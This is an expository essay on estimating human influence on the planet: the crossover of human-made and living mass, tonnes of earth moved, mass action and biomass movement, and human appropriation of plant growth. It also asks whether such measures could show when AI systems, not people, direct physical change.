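The published crossover date is 2020 ± 6 years. Elhacham and colleagues obtained the margin from a Monte Carlo simulation. They repeated the calculation 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from their likely ranges, and noted the year in which the two masses crossed each time. The margin is one standard deviation of those years. If the results follow a bell curve, there are about two chances in three that the crossover falls between 2014 and 2026.

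A short calculation gives nearly the same margin. The estimate of living mass has an error of 16%, and the estimate of human-made mass has an error of 6%. If the errors are independent, the error in the ratio of the two masses is

√(16² + 6²) ≈ 17%.

The human-made stock grows by 30 Gt a year on a base of about 1,100 Gt, or 2.7% a year, while living mass stays level. The ratio therefore also rises by 2.7% a year, and an error of 17% in the ratio moves the crossing point by

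17 ÷ 2.7 ≈ 6 years.

With a growth rate of 3.5%, which matches a doubling every 20 years, the margin would be five years. Nearly all of the error comes from the estimate of plant mass. Even if the figure for human-made mass were exact, the margin would still be 16 ÷ 2.7, or just under six years, so better cement statistics would hardly make the date more precise.

The same rule applies to any quantity that grows steadily towards a given level. Slow growth requires an accurate measurement, because each 1% of error shifts the estimated date of reaching that level by a third of a year or more. If the quantity doubled every year, a measurement that was wrong by a factor of two would shift the date by only a year.

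### How definitions move the date

The statistical margin covers only errors in measuring the chosen quantities. Choosing different quantities can shift the date by much more, and Elhacham and colleagues calculated the date for several alternatives.

| Change to the comparison | Crossover |
|---|---|
| None | 2020 |
| Count people or livestock as human-made | 2020 |
| Leave out timber and paper | 2020 |
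| Count crops and trees on farms as human-made | 2014 |
| Add objects discarded since 1900 | 2013 |
| Add the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air | 1996 |
| Add earthworks, dredging and mining waste | 1975 |
| Weigh living things with their water | 2037 |
| Weigh living things with their water, and add discarded objects | 2031 |

The wet figures rely on measured ratios of fresh to dry plant weight: 2.1 for roots (from four tree species), 1.9 for stems (62 species) and 3.0 for leaves (218 species). Overall, life weighs about 2.2 Tt wet, roughly twice its dry weight. The 2037 crossover date also depends on growth continuing to compound. If builders kept adding a constant 30 Gt a year, the second 1.1 Tt would take 37 years, and the crossover would come in the late 2050s.

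To get 1975, the researchers added up what people have dug, dredged and dumped since 1900, mostly using estimates by Cooper and colleagues. For construction, they assumed that builders shift twice as much earth as the cement and aggregates they use. The result increases the human-made mass several times over, but it is a running total rather than a stock. Nothing is subtracted, so soil that one crew digs and another moves ten years later would count twice.

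The counterfactual test can narrow these alternatives by counting crops as directed change and excluding carbon dioxide. Earthworks and mining waste are a mixture of directed digging and unwanted heaps. Discarded objects are harder to classify. People chose to make them, but would still throw things away if the waste in landfills disappeared, so it seems best to count an object as directed while it is in use and as a by-product afterwards. Under that rule, the plausible dates for directed mass overtaking dry living mass range from 2014 to 2020, which is well within the statistical margin.

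### Why one estimate is 30 times larger

In 2017 a group composed mainly of geologists and archaeologists arrived at a mass of about 30 Tt. Zalasiewicz, Williams and colleagues, in *Scale and diversity of the physical technosphere*, included the ground that people have altered as well as the objects standing on it. For each kind of land they multiplied area by thickness by density. Urban areas, for example, cover 3.7 million square kilometres, and they assumed a layer two metres thick with a density of 1.5 tonnes per cubic metre:

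3.7 × 10¹² m² × 2 m × 1.5 t/m³ = 11.1 × 10¹² t, or 11.1 Tt.

Rural housing adds 6.3 trillion tonnes (Tt), pasture 5.0 Tt, cropland 3.8 Tt and trawled sea floor 2.3 Tt. Most of the 30 Tt total is therefore soil, rubble and sediment.

The thicknesses are rough estimates. Zalasiewicz and colleagues cite an average of 1.6 metres of artificial ground in London, and eight to ten metres in the historic core. Using 1.6 metres instead of two for all urban land would remove 2.2 Tt, which is twice the combined weight of all the objects in the 2020 estimate. They check their total by spreading the land-based part over the half of the Earth's land that people have modified. This gives an average layer of about 27 centimetres, within the range of 10 to 200 centimetres they assumed for the separate parts. An average of those thicknesses could hardly fall outside their range, so the check mainly tests the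 area.

Both groups' arithmetic is correct. A geologist who wants to know what layer our civilisation will leave in the rocks has good reason to include ploughed soil and trawled mud, but the larger total is too broad as a measure of directed change. Trawler crews want fish, and would be glad if their nets left the sea floor undisturbed. A farmer does choose to plough, but someone who grazes sheep on a hillside chooses the grass and the sheep, but not the top ten centimetres of the hill.

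### Where the mass is

Galbraith and colleagues classified the objects in the technosphere by the physical outcome that led people to make or maintain them, whatever the material. A hunting knife is classed under getting food and a kitchen knife under preparing it. A block of flats counts as housing even if the developer cared only about the investment. They tried the scheme on the tools and belongings of two hunter-gatherer societies and on 389 classes of traded goods, and could place nearly everything, although objects that deal with information were hard to classify.

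About half of the mass is in buildings and about a third is in transport infrastructure. The table lists some categories of each. The last column gives the uncertainty as a factor. For example, an estimate of 60 Gt with a factor of 5 means the true value very probably lies between 12 and 300 Gt.

| Use | Mass (Gt) | Uncertainty factor |
|---|---|---|
| Roads, railways, bridges and tunnels | 380 | 2 |
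| Homes, offices, shops and hotels | 360 | 2 |
| Dams, sewers and other control of water | 60 | 5 |
| Storage and logistics | 57 | 3 |
| Making and maintaining goods | 40 | 3 |
| Communications infrastructure | 13 | 5 |
| Storing, processing and displaying information | 4 | 5 |
| Land vehicles | 4 | 2 |
| Aircraft | 0.002 | 3 |

Things that can move make up 1.6% of the total, or about 17 Gt, which is close to the live weight of all the animals on Earth. They include nearly all the machinery that digs, carries and assembles. Movable equipment for extracting materials, for instance, weighs about 0.4 Gt, and mining companies use it to move many times its own weight every year.

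The classification helps in judging direction because every object in it must have an intended use, which is evidence that somebody wanted objects of that kind. An intended use doesn't show who selected a particular object, though, and the categories are based on the assumption that the users are human. Galbraith and colleagues point out that general-purpose robots, able to do most human tasks, would not fit easily into any of the categories.

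### Growth that feeds on itself

Trucks, quarries, cement works and roads all make it easier to build more trucks, quarries, cement works and roads. Chemists call a process autocatalytic when its products speed it up, and Galbraith and colleagues apply the term to the technosphere. In its simplest form,

d*T*/d*t* = *cT*,

where *T* is the mass of the technosphere and *c* is its growth rate. If *c* stays constant, *T* grows exponentially. A value of 3.6% a year fits the record since 1900 well, and especially well since 1970, when the data are probably better. Over the past century the mass per person rose from 18 to 140 tonnes. Termites and beavers build too, but a termite mound does not help to make further mounds except by keeping termites alive, so the mass of the mounds stays in step with the mass of the termites.

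A good exponential fit does not show that the technosphere grows by itself. Extrapolated back from today, the curve gives a technosphere of one tonne in about 1330, but by then the Great Pyramid, which weighs some six million tonnes, was almost four thousand years old. The average growth rate must have been below 0.1% a year for most of history. Galbraith and colleagues conclude that *c* depends on labour, skill, energy, resources and how societies organise themselves, and that it could fall to zero or below. They also state that autocatalysis does not imply autonomy, because people still have to take part in making and maintaining things. This partly answers Haff, because they accept that the technosphere reinforces its own growth but not that nobody can steer it.

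Their account of how equipment speeds up work is also revealing. They write the rate at which people produce some output *x* as

d*x*/d*t* = *A* × *N* × *T* × *ε*,

where *A* is the time that each person spends on the activity, *N* is the number of people, *T* is the mass of the equipment they use and *ε* covers everything else that affects efficiency. Doubling the equipment doubles the output for the same hours of work, at least until returns diminish. But the terms multiply, so if nobody spends any time on the activity, output is zero however much equipment there is. That was a fair simplification for a shovel or a truck with a driver. For a mine whose trucks, routes and digging plans all ran on software, the formula would need another term for work that no person does. The mass curve itself could look the same either way, because a self-reinforcing process produces exponential growth whether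 people or software place the orders.

### How far the estimates disagree

The 6% error on human-made mass comes from within one set of accounts, and estimates from different studies disagree by more. Streeck, Baumgart and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying material stocks in long-lived products*, reviewed 32 studies and divided the highest estimate of each stock by the lowest. For worldwide stocks such as buildings, roads or power plants, the median ratio was 2.1. It was 1.6 for roads and 7 for non-residential buildings. The gaps were wider for single materials within one use, and two estimates of the copper in the world's non-residential buildings differed by a factor of 100.

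The studies use two main methods. Top-down studies follow the bank-balance approach, starting with national statistics on materials. Bottom-up studies count buildings, kilometres of road or vehicles, and multiply by the typical amount of material in each. Both depend on patchy data. Streeck and colleagues note that estimates of floor space in the United States from official statistics and from remote sensing differ by a factor of three. One study found 38% more concrete in the foundations and supports of bridges than the drawings showed. Figures for the material in a cubic metre of building often come from a handful of structures, mostly in richer countries. Estimates agree best for the places that researchers have studied most closely, such as Vienna, where estimates for housing differ by only 4%.

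Two estimates of the total mass of the world's buildings are close, but their figures for non-residential buildings differ several-fold. In *Weighing the global built environment*, Haberl, Baumgart and colleagues (2025) combined satellite measurements of building volume with figures for the material per cubic metre, and mapped the world's buildings in squares 90 metres across. They found 547 Gt, with a range of 391 to 672 Gt. In *From extraction to end-uses and waste management*, Wiedenhofer, Streeck and colleagues (2024) used a top-down model of 177 countries and got 524 Gt. The model assigns 234 Gt of its total to non-residential buildings, such as factories and warehouses, whereas the satellite study identifies only 33 Gt as non-residential and another 41 Gt as possibly so.

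The model of Wiedenhofer and colleagues also appears to provide the newest total for all human-made objects, 1,093 Gt in 2016. Roads account for 313 Gt, other civil engineering for 243 Gt, and everything apart from buildings and infrastructure for 13 Gt. Galbraith and colleagues date the model's figure for buildings to 2021, but it exactly matches the 2016 figure. The date matters because the stock grows by almost a fifth in five years.

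If 1,093 Gt is right for 2016, human-made mass equalled dry living mass about four years earlier than Elhacham and colleagues calculated, which is within their margin of error. That estimate would also make the familiar figure of a trillion tonnes out of date. Adding 30 Gt a year since 2016 gives about 1.4 trillion tonnes for 2026, and growth of 3.6% a year gives nearly 1.6 trillion. Both are extrapolations, and even the current rate of increase is uncertain. Galbraith and colleagues put it at 110 million tonnes a day, or 40 Gt a year, a third more than the 30 Gt in the earlier study.

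Agreement among the totals is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them share data and authors. Krausmann, whose accounts supplied the 2020 estimate, also helped build the newer model, and Haberl and Wiedenhofer worked on both the satellite study and the technosphere classification. A cautious reader might therefore apply the satellite study's spread, roughly 25% either way, to the whole human-made stock. The error in the ratio would then be √(16² + 25²), or about 30%, and the margin on the crossover date would grow from six years to about 11. An error of a factor of two would move the crossover date by one doubling time, about 20 years.

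Forecasts are even more uncertain. *Exploring global, economy-wide material trajectories and associated environmental pressures* (Ekholm, Springare and colleagues, 2026) projects the stock from 2020 to 2100 under several scenarios for the world economy. The stock grows by 55% in the scenario with the lowest demand for materials, and to nine times its 2020 size in the one with the highest. That is about 0.5% and 2.8% a year, so even the fastest projected growth is slower than the average since 1900.

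### How well mass measures direction

Of the planetary totals, the mass of objects in use probably comes closest to a stock of directed change, because it leaves out most by-products. It still misses directed changes that leave no object behind. The total includes a tunnel's concrete lining but not the rock that engineers removed. A farmer who fells a wood to plant wheat makes a deliberate and very visible change but adds nothing to human-made mass. The clearing of perhaps a trillion tonnes of plants since farming began affects the comparison only by reducing the mass of living things against which human-made mass is weighed.

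Weight is also a poor guide to what an object does. Galbraith and colleagues observe that extracting a kilogram of gold can do far more environmental damage than extracting a kilogram of gravel, and that a jet burns fuel extremely fast for its size. The problem is worse for questions about AI, because everything people use to store, process and display information weighs only about 4 Gt, or 0.4% of the total. The 6% error on human-made mass is about 66 Gt, nearly four times the weight of all movable objects, so doubling the world's stock of vehicles, machines and computers would change the total by less than the error.

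The measure also does not record who made the decisions. Top-down accounts start from a country's cement consumption, so they do not identify individual buildings. Bottom-up studies start from individual buildings and roads, so researchers could in principle record who designed and approved each one. Buildings and the transport system make up about nine-tenths of the technosphere, so a sample of decisions about these two would account for most of the mass. Software that lays out housing estates and chooses road routes would therefore matter far more to this measure than software that designs chips. The sample would have to be limited to new construction, since nearly all the existing stock reflects choices that people made before AI could have made them.

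## Measuring the material humans move

The total amount of rock and soil that people move in a year includes digging, which the stock of human-made objects leaves out. In *Humans are the most significant global geomorphological driving force*, Cooper, Brown and colleagues (2018), most of whom worked at the British Geological Survey, estimated this total at 316 Gt for 2015. The rounded figure of 320 Gt comes from their estimate.

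### From production figures to moved earth

Mining companies and governments report how much coal, metal and cement is produced, but seldom how much rock is moved in the process. Cooper and colleagues therefore estimated the amount of rock moved by applying multipliers to production figures.

| Component | 2015 (Gt) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 8 | Reported production |
| Waste rock and soil from coal mining | 66 | Coal × 8.4 |
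| Other minerals and their waste | 27 | Production of 54 minerals × a ratio for each |
| Cement | 4 | Reported production |
| Sand, gravel and crushed stone | 64 | Cement × 15.7 |
| Earthworks for construction | 137 | Cement, sand, gravel and stone × 2 |
| Dredging | 10 | The industry's turnover ÷ the cost of a cubic metre |

Miners call the ratio of waste to mineral the stripping ratio. It can reach 25 for hard coal in a surface mine, whereas underground mines move little waste. Cooper and colleagues estimated a world average for coal for each year from the ratios in different countries and the share of coal that came from surface mines. By their estimate, the waste moved per tonne of coal rose from 0.4 tonnes in 1925 to 8.4 tonnes in 2015, largely because bigger excavators and trucks let companies dig through more rock to reach the coal.

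No one publishes a world total for aggregates such as sand and gravel. The researchers took the ratio of aggregates to cement in countries that report both, and applied it to the world's cement. Because they set earthworks at twice the cement and aggregates, the three construction rows of the table reduce to one sum:

4.1 Gt of cement × (1 + 15.7) × 3 ≈ 205 Gt.

About 65% of the total thus rests on a single reported number, multiplied by 50.

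The assumption about earthworks is the weakest part of the estimate. In their supplement, Cooper and colleagues compare the earth moved in a sample of projects with the cement and aggregates used. The ratio of earth moved to materials used was 1.7 for six building projects, 2.1 for six railways and 21.5 for 12 major roads. If only a tenth of the world's cement and aggregates went into roads like those, and the ratio stayed at two for the rest, the total would rise to about 450 Gt. If the ratio were one everywhere, which the researchers consider the minimum, the total would fall to 247 Gt.

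They describe 316 Gt as conservative, and they left out a good deal, including brick clay, unsurfaced roads, cuttings for mountain roads, and the sea floor that trawlers disturb. But they also used twice their own minimum for the largest component, so the true figure could be lower. A range of 250 to 450 Gt is probably a fairer summary than a figure given to three significant digits.

### Earlier estimates and the soil that farms lose

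The geologist Roger Hooke made a much lower estimate in 1994. In *Human Impacts on the Landscape*, Hooke writes that people in the United States were moving about 0.8 Gt a year to build houses, 3.2 Gt to extract minerals and 3 Gt to build roads. He scaled this up to 30 to 35 Gt a year for the world. The annual series from Cooper and colleagues has 94 Gt for 1990, roughly three times as much. Hooke's estimate is lower partly because he left out commercial buildings, dams and levees.

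*On the history of humans as geomorphic agents* (Hooke, 2000) extended the estimate back 5,000 years by dividing the mass of ancient works by the number of people who built them and the years they took. For example, about 20,000 people built the Mayan city of Copán over some 400 years and moved 5.3 million tonnes of material, or about 0.7 tonnes per person a year. The modern average was six tonnes per person a year worldwide and about 30 in the United States.

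Hooke also separated the earth that people move intentionally from the soil that farming loses to wind and water, which he called an unwanted by-product. At the time, feeding one person took about 0.3 hectares of cropland, losing 35 tonnes of soil per hectare a year, and 0.6 hectares of pasture, losing 10 tonnes:

0.3 × 35 + 0.6 × 10 = 16.5 tonnes per person a year.

That is nearly three times the intentional figure. Hooke allowed for lower losses where American and European farmers had learned to conserve soil. In the teaching exercise *Humans as Geomorphic Agents*, Riihimaki reads a world total of 115 Gt a year off Hooke's graph. Intentional digging accounts for about 36 Gt of this (six tonnes for each of six billion people), so farm erosion would make up more than two-thirds.

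*Humans as geologic agents* (Wilkinson, 2005) also included farming, but compared the human rate with a much older natural one. Wilkinson used the volume of sedimentary rock that survives from the past half-billion years to estimate roughly how fast wind, water and ice used to wear down the continents, and got a few tens of metres per million years. Live Science's *Earth Movers* gives Wilkinson's natural rate as about 60 feet (18 metres) per million years. *The earth moves most for humans* (Ball, 2005) reports a human rate of 360 metres per million years.

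If ice-free land covers 133 million square kilometres and rock weighs 2.5 tonnes per cubic metre, the natural rate of 18 metres per million years is about 6 Gt a year, and the human rate of 360 metres is about 120 Gt. The human figure is close to Hooke's 115 Gt, but the natural figure is less than half of what most researchers think rivers carry to the sea today.

### When people overtook rivers and glaciers

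Wilkinson concluded that people became the main agents of erosion late in the first millennium AD. Cooper and colleagues put the date at about 1955. Both dates are reasonable because the studies compare different human flows with different natural ones.

Cooper and colleagues took their river figures from Syvitski and Kettner, who estimated that rivers carried 15.1 Gt of sediment a year to the sea before human influence and carry 12.8 Gt now. The present figure is lower because dams hold back so much sediment, even though farming and building wash extra soil into rivers. The University of Maine poster *Human Impacts on the Landscape*, based largely on Hooke's work, gives 24 Gt a year for rivers, 4.3 Gt for glaciers, and 2 to 3 Gt for wind, waves and slopes together. It also lists 25 to 40 Gt that winding rivers move from the outside of one bend to the inside of the next.

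The table combines these natural flows with the annual series from Cooper and colleagues, which begins in 1925. The last column adds farm erosion at Hooke's rate of 16.5 tonnes per person, except for the long-run erosion date, which comes from Wilkinson. The early dates are rough because they depend on estimates of past population.

| Natural flow | Gt a year | Overtaken by digging alone | Overtaken by digging and farm erosion |
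|---|---|---|---|
| Glaciers today | 4.3 | 1927 | First millennium |
| Long-run natural erosion | 6 | 1937 | Late first millennium |
| Rivers before human influence | 15.1 | 1955 | Late 1700s |
| Rivers today, higher estimate | 24 | 1962 | Late 1800s |
| All of the poster's natural flows, with river bends | 56–71 | 1976–1982 | 1950s |

Uncertainty about how much sediment rivers deliver makes little difference to the date when digging alone overtook it. *Erosion and Sediment Yield* gives 15 to 20 Gt as the most commonly cited range, which moves the date only from 1955 to 1959. The shift is small because digging was growing by about 8% a year in the 1950s. Even if the estimates of digging for that decade were twice the true amount, the date would be only about ten years later.

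Including farm erosion changes the crossover dates far more, because farm erosion grew only as fast as the population for most of history. Including it makes the crossover with rivers well over a century earlier and the crossover with long-run erosion about a thousand years earlier. But farm erosion is a by-product, so the crossover for directed change falls in the twentieth century.

The choice of natural flows also affects how dominant people appear today. The total of 316 Gt is about 25 times the lower estimate of what rivers now deliver to the sea. It is ten times the poster's natural flows without the river bends, which matches Galbraith and colleagues' comparison, but only about five times the flows with them.

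### Multiplying mass by distance

Counting tonnes alone is a problem because ploughing would dominate the total. Hooke estimates that ploughs turn over about 1,500 Gt of soil a year, nearly five times the total estimated by Cooper and colleagues, while the University of Maine poster gives 3,500 Gt. Ploughing also counts as directed, because a farmer would stop if the plough no longer turned the soil. Hooke leaves it out, arguing that most of the soil only moves from furrow to ridge and then washes back, leaving no permanent landform.

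A more general way to handle such cases is to account for distance. *Hillslopes, rivers, plows, and trucks* (Haff, 2010) compares natural and technological transport using "mass action", the mass moved multiplied by the distance it travels. If ploughing moves 1,500 Gt of soil a year by 30 centimetres, its mass action is only 0.45 Gt km a year. Mass action also includes freight, which counts of moved earth leave out once the material has left the mine.

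Suppose a quarry moves five million tonnes of stone a year from the rock face to a crusher two kilometres away. Its mass action is

5 million t × 2 km = 10 million t km.

Now suppose a railway carries a tenth of that stone to a city 1,000 km away:

0.5 million t × 1,000 km = 500 million t km.

The railway moves one-tenth of the mass but has 50 times the mass action. If a landslide closed the line and trains had to take a 1,500 km detour, the railway's mass action would rise by half, although the same stone would end up in the same city.

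The same effect appears at the scale of the planet. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2025) cites United Nations figures that put international shipping at more than 100,000 Gt km a year. The 316 Gt of earth that people move would have to travel more than 300 km on average to match that. If it travelled two kilometres, as in the quarry, the total would be about 630 Gt km. People move more earth than rivers do, but usually over short distances, so rivers would be far ahead by this measure if their 15 Gt of sediment travelled 1,000 km, which would make 15,000 Gt km.

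Mass action has one advantage as a guide to direction. *Technology and human purpose* (Haff, 2012) starts from the fact that friction and obstacles oppose the movement of solid objects over the ground. A river can carry silt downhill without anyone intending it, but a load of bricks will not cross a county unless someone has built a road and picked a destination. Haff therefore argues that an account of technological transport has to include purpose. Long-distance freight is directed almost by definition, which is not true of all moved earth.

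But moving material farther does not necessarily involve more choices. The quarry needs 50,000 trips a year with 100-tonne trucks, and someone or something has to assign each truck to a place at the rock face. The railway needs 250 trips with 2,000-tonne trains, all along a fixed line. The quarry probably involves many more decisions about where material goes, even though its mass action is much smaller.

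### The movement of living bodies

Rosenberg and colleagues apply the same multiplication to living bodies and call the result biomass movement. The world's eight billion people weigh about 0.4 Gt in total, and each travels about 10,000 km a year, or some 30 km a day. Their biomass movement is therefore about 4,000 Gt km a year, with an uncertainty range of 3,400 to 7,000.

The human figure is the sum of travel by each mode of transport in four groups of countries, from the poorest to the richest, based on travel databases, national studies and published research. Gaps in the data were filled with the average of two models. One assumed that people in countries without data travel as much as the average for their income group, and the other predicted travel from GDP per person. Data on walking and cycling, and on poorer countries generally, are scarce.

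For animals, the researchers took the total mass of each group mostly from earlier research and combined it with tracking data, models, or typical speeds and hours of activity. The bird estimate uses tracks from about 6,000 birds. Wild land mammals came to about 30 Gt km a year, birds to 30, and land arthropods, which include insects and spiders, to 40. The human total is more than 40 times as large on these best estimates. Because tracking may miss many small movements, the researchers also calculated an upper bound of about 700 Gt km for all wild land animals. The human total is still more than five times that.

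Besides the 65% in cars and on motorcycles, about 10% of human biomass movement is in aircraft, 5% on trains and 20% on foot or by bicycle. Walking alone comes to about 600 Gt km, which is six times the best estimate for wild land animals but slightly less than the upper bound of that estimate. People on foot therefore probably account for more biomass movement than all wild land animals, though the reverse is possible.

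The biomass movement of marine animals has fallen from about 80,000 Gt km a year in 1850 to about 30,000 now, mainly because of fishing and whaling. Large animals, which travel furthest, declined the most. Human biomass movement rose 40-fold over the same period but is still less than a seventh of the marine total. The marine figures are uncertain by a factor of about five. Taken at face value, the loss of 50,000 Gt km a year is more than 12 times current human biomass movement. Fishing crews intended to catch fish, but presumably few wanted to leave fewer in the sea, so one of the largest human effects in these data is a by-product.

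Counting only bodies also leaves out vehicles. The world's 1.3 billion cars weigh about 2 Gt, and Rosenberg and colleagues put the mass movement of passenger vehicles at about 40,000 Gt km a year, similar to the biomass movement of all life. Moving food adds another 8,000 Gt km a year, twice the figure for human bodies.

Biomass movement is a poor way to detect a shift from human to AI direction. It counts a passenger the same whether a person or software drives, and it leaves out empty driverless cars and ships with no crew. The mass movement of vehicles and cargo would include those cars and ships. The passenger total is still a useful baseline for how much people move themselves.

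### Tonnage as a guide to direction

Moved earth is measured as a yearly flow, so it shows sudden changes that would barely appear in the accumulated mass of human-made objects. In the series from Cooper and colleagues, the total fell by a fifth between 1929 and 1932, as the Depression cut demand for coal and cement. It had passed the flow from glaciers in 1927 but dropped back below it for two years. It fell again in 1945, by 16%.

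The world total would still miss many changes in how mines are run, because it depends on assumed multipliers. If planning software allowed a mine to reach the same coal while moving a tenth less rock, coal output would stay the same, and so would the estimate until somebody revised the stripping ratio. Detecting such changes would require records from the machines. Some mines have these records, and suppliers of driverless trucks already publish the tonnage their fleets have hauled. Mines could record each load's weight, its destination and which person or program sent it there. Earthworks are harder to measure this way, since much of the world's construction is small and leaves no such records.

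Another weakness is that most of the material is not what people were trying to get. Coal, cement and aggregates make up 76 Gt of the 2015 total, about a quarter. Most of the rest is rock and soil that people moved to reach something else or to make room for it. Removing it still counts as directed under the counterfactual test, but its weight depends more on geology than on people's decisions. Cooper and colleagues estimate that miners now have to dig up between four and 20 tonnes of rock to make a ring containing four grams of gold.

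The amount of rock moved per tonne of metal also changes over time. Copper miners worked ore with about 9% copper in the early 1800s and 2.5% in the early 1900s, and now work ore with as little as 0.77%. A tonne of copper therefore took about 11 tonnes of ore, then 40, and now up to 130, before counting any waste rock. This increase comes from poorer ore, so tonnages alone would wrongly suggest that people direct many times more change for each tonne of copper than they did two centuries ago. Falling ore quality distorts the share of tonnes that AI systems direct less than it distorts the total, because a decline across all mines raises both the numerator and the denominator. The share would still mislead if AI systems planned mostly the large surface mines, where each decision moves the most rock.

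## Measuring the plant growth and land humans take

Clearing a wood to grow wheat changes which plants grow, how much they grow in a year, and how much of that growth people remove, but it adds little to human-made mass or to most counts of moved earth. Ecologists measure these effects on plants as the human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP), which is roughly the plant growth that people harvest or prevent.

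### The formula

Haberl, Erb and Krausmann (2014), in *Human Appropriation of Net Primary Production*, define HANPP by comparing two amounts of plant growth on the same land. Potential NPP is what natural vegetation would produce in today's climate if nobody used the land. The other amount is what remains after harvest for animals, fungi and microbes to live on:

HANPP = potential NPP − NPP left after harvest.

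People can reduce what is left by taking plants away or by making the land grow less, so the same quantity is also

HANPP = harvest + (potential NPP − actual NPP).

The term in brackets is the growth lost through land use. It is negative where farmers make the land grow more than it would on its own. Harvest here also includes straw left on the field and roots that die when the farmer cuts the crop.

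Suppose natural vegetation on a hectare of dry land would produce three tonnes of carbon a year. The table compares a rain-fed crop on that hectare with an irrigated one.

| Tonnes of carbon a year | Rain-fed | Irrigated |
|---|---|---|
| Potential NPP | 3 | 3 |
| Actual NPP | 2 | 8 |
| Harvest | 1.5 | 6 |
| Left after harvest | 0.5 | 2 |
| Growth lost through land use | 1 | −5 |
| HANPP | 2.5 | 1 |
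| HANPP as a share of potential NPP | 83% | 33% |

Both formulas give the same answer for the irrigated field, since 3 − 2 = 1 and 6 − 5 = 1. The farmer harvests four times as much after irrigating, but HANPP falls by more than half because more plant matter is also left in the field. If the farmer took only four tonnes and left the other four, HANPP would be −1. *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century* (Krausmann, Erb and colleagues, 2013) names the Nile delta and the Netherlands as places where irrigation or heavy fertiliser use has raised plant growth above its natural level.

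Nobody can observe the natural vegetation of land that people have farmed for centuries, so researchers have to estimate potential NPP with computer models of how plants respond to climate and soil. They take crop and timber harvests from national statistics and multiply them by standard factors to add straw, branches and roots. Grazing rarely appears in the statistics, so researchers estimate how much the world's livestock must eat, subtract the feed that farmers give them, and assume the animals grazed the rest.

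### Why estimates range from 3% to 55%

The best-known early estimates come from Vitousek and colleagues, who published three in 1986, one for each meaning of "appropriate" they considered reasonable. The table lists them alongside two later definitions, with figures from the review by Haberl and colleagues.

| Definition | What it counts | Gt of carbon a year | Share of potential NPP |
|---|---|---|---|
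| Vitousek, low | Plants that people and livestock eat, and wood that people use | 2.6 | 3% |
| Vitousek, middle | The above, all growth on cropland and tree plantations, and plants lost to logging, clearing and fires | 20.3 | 27% |
| Vitousek, high | The above, and growth lost by converting land | 29.5 | 39% |
| Wright, 1990 | Potential NPP minus what is left, ignoring wood harvest and fires | 17.7 | 24% |
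| Standard, 2007 | Potential NPP minus what is left, including wood harvest and fires | 15.6 | 24% |

These definitions can give very different totals for the irrigated hectare. If people ate three tonnes of carbon in grain from it, the low definition would count those three tonnes. The middle definition would count all eight tonnes, because the whole field is cropland, and the standard definition would count one tonne.

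The definitions differ because their inventors wanted to know different things. Wright wanted to predict how many species human land use endangers, so he counted only the food that other species lose. The standard definition keeps that approach, so any plant growth that an irrigated field leaves for other species lowers the total attributed to humans.

Errors in the data add to the spread of estimates. Rojstaczer, Sterling and Moore (2001) used a Monte Carlo simulation in *Human Appropriation of Photosynthesis Products* and found that the human share could lie anywhere from 10% to 55%. They considered this range too wide to show whether people were approaching a crisis. Erb and colleagues (2009) called it seriously exaggerated because Rojstaczer and colleagues had not used all the available data. Haberl and colleagues report that a later recalculation of Vitousek's three estimates, with much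 better data for 2000, confirmed the originals, and they conclude that definitions explain most of the disagreement. Their conclusion is convincing for the gap between 3% and 39%, but two more recent estimates that share the standard definition still differ by six percentage points.

Haberl also led the 2007 study that set the standard. He told Scientific American that 23.8% less plant energy remained in ecosystems than there would be without human activity. The human share ranged from 11% in central Asia to 63% in southern Asia. Older figures stayed in use, though. *How does the earth system generate and maintain thermodynamic disequilibrium* (2011) took 40% as its best guess and converted it to about 30 TW to compare it with the energy people get from fuel.

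### Why HANPP grew more slowly than population

Krausmann and colleagues applied the standard definition to nine separate years between 1910 and 2005. HANPP rose from 6.9 to 14.8 Gt of carbon a year, or from 13% to 25% of potential NPP. It roughly doubled while the population almost quadrupled and economic output grew more than 17-fold. Under different assumptions about harvests, soil erosion and deforestation, the increase ranged from 99% to 129%, so the doubling is more certain than the exact level in any year.

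HANPP per person fell from 3.9 to 2.3 tonnes of carbon a year. If it had stayed at 3.9 tonnes, the 6.4 billion people alive in 2005 would have appropriated about 25 Gt, more than 40% of potential NPP.

People did not achieve this by each using much less plant matter. The harvest grew almost exactly in step with population, because richer diets and greater use of timber offset the fall in firewood use as people switched to fossil fuels. Tractors also freed land that had fed working animals, which in Austria before 1950 needed 15% to 20% of all farmland. Livestock farming became more efficient too. Producing a tonne of animal products took 29 tonnes of grazed plants in 1961 and 17 tonnes by 2005.

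Higher crop yields mattered most. In 1910 the harvest on cropland equalled 41% of potential NPP, and another 49% was lost because crops grew less than natural vegetation would have. By 2005 the harvest had risen to 69% and the loss had shrunk to 21%. Farmers were harvesting two-thirds more of each hectare's potential, while the total share they appropriated, harvest plus loss, stayed at 90%. HANPP on cropland increased mainly because the cropped area nearly doubled, from 7 to 13 million square kilometres.

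In the model that Krausmann and colleagues used, a changing climate and extra carbon dioxide, an unwanted by-product of burning fuel, raised potential NPP during the century. This made human appropriation look smaller. If potential NPP had stayed at its 1910 level, the 2005 share would have been about 28% instead of 25%. The effect is uncertain, because satellite-based estimates for 1982 to 2009 show almost no change in the world's actual plant growth, while models typically show an increase.

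Future HANPP depends heavily on energy policy. Krausmann and colleagues project that HANPP will reach 27% to 29% of potential NPP by 2050 if past gains in efficiency continue, but 44% if people also grow very large amounts of plants for fuel.

### The latest figures

The most detailed data now come from *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* (2025), by Matej, Weidinger and colleagues. They combined satellite images with official statistics to map 32 kinds of land use for every year in squares about a kilometre across. If a country reported a certain area of cropland, for example, they assigned it first to the squares that looked most like fields, then to less likely ones until they reached the total.

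The table gives their results for 2020. The masses are in gigatonnes of carbon a year, and some sums are slightly off because of rounding. Wilderness is each total minus the other uses.

| Land use | Area (million km²) | Potential NPP | Harvest | Growth lost | HANPP | Share of potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropland | 15.7 | 8.6 | 6.8 | −0.9 | 5.9 | 68% |
| Grazing land | 47.1 | 23.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 15% |
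| Forestry | 19.9 | 14.5 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 11% |
| Built-up land | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 83% |
| Wilderness | 47.3 | 15.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 131.6 | 62.3 | 10.3 | 1.4 | 11.7 | 19% |

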